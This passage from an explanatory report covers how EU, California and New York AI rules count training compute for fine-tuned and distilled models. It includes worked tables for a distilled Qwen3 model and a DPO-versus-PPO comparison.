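| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Exempt if other models could use it | Counts |
| Training only for safety | Counts | Counts | Exempt |

Leaving out the teacher's compute can also cause problems for a regulator. A student trained with 10^24 FLOPs in total could learn from a teacher trained with 10^26 and stay well below the threshold, even if it inherited many of the teacher's abilities. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute, but a compute table in a research paper has no similar safeguard.

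### Fine-tuning and distillation in US state laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model, so post-training counts toward the threshold. The definition has no separate rule for distillation, and the compute used to train a teacher model isn't obviously part of the student's total.

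The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, addresses distillation directly. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeds $5 million. Nobody therefore has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the amended definition may differ.

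The $5 million minimum would exclude many distillation runs. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of six smaller models on R1's data took at most about 7,000 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, or about $14,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and hardly any alignment run would come close to that threshold.

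### The EU rule applied to a distilled model

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Liu and colleagues distilled from its own GRPO checkpoint is a convenient test case. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so by the 6N rule, pretraining the base model took about 864,000 EFLOP.

| Item | Compute (EFLOP) | EU cumulative count | Comparison with GRPO, starting from the base model |
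|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 864,000 | Include | Leave out, because both methods need it |
| Training the teacher with GRPO | 10.1 | Leave out | Include |
| Distillation | 0.2 | Include | Include |
| **Total** | | **864,000.2** | **10.3** |

The model is at about 9% of the regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and alignment used too little compute to change that. The permitted error of 30% is about 259,000 EFLOP, roughly 26,000 times the compute of the whole GRPO run. Using GRPO alone would have given a total of 864,010.1 EFLOP, which is the same for any legal purpose.

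A researcher who applied the EU's exemptions but left the shared pretraining out of the count would again get the 50-fold saving, which holds only for someone who already has the teacher model.

The rule also counts compute differently depending on how specialists are combined. Liu and colleagues merged two specialists by distillation, so only the 0.55 EFLOP for that step would count in addition to pretraining. If they had averaged the specialists' weights instead, the 10.7 EFLOP used to train the specialists would count, because the final model would contain those weights.

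Using the EU rule to compare methods can reverse their ranking. Under that rule, PPO's compute count in the earlier invented example no longer has to include training the reward model or updating the value model. It may not have to include the preference data either, since only the reward model trains on those pairs. The guidelines don't settle this, so the table gives both readings. The table assumes the judge's grading counts as part of generating the data.

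| What counts | DPO (EFLOP) | PPO (EFLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 22.6 | 42.7 |
| EU rule, including data for the reward model | 22.6 | 34.1 |
| EU rule, excluding data for the reward model | 22.6 | 15.4 |
| EU rule, if the team publishes the preference data | 3.8 | 15.4 |

On the narrower reading, DPO appears to take about 50% more compute than PPO, although its total compute is only about half of PPO's. If the team published its preference data, DPO would appear to take a quarter of PPO's compute, even though the training would be the same.
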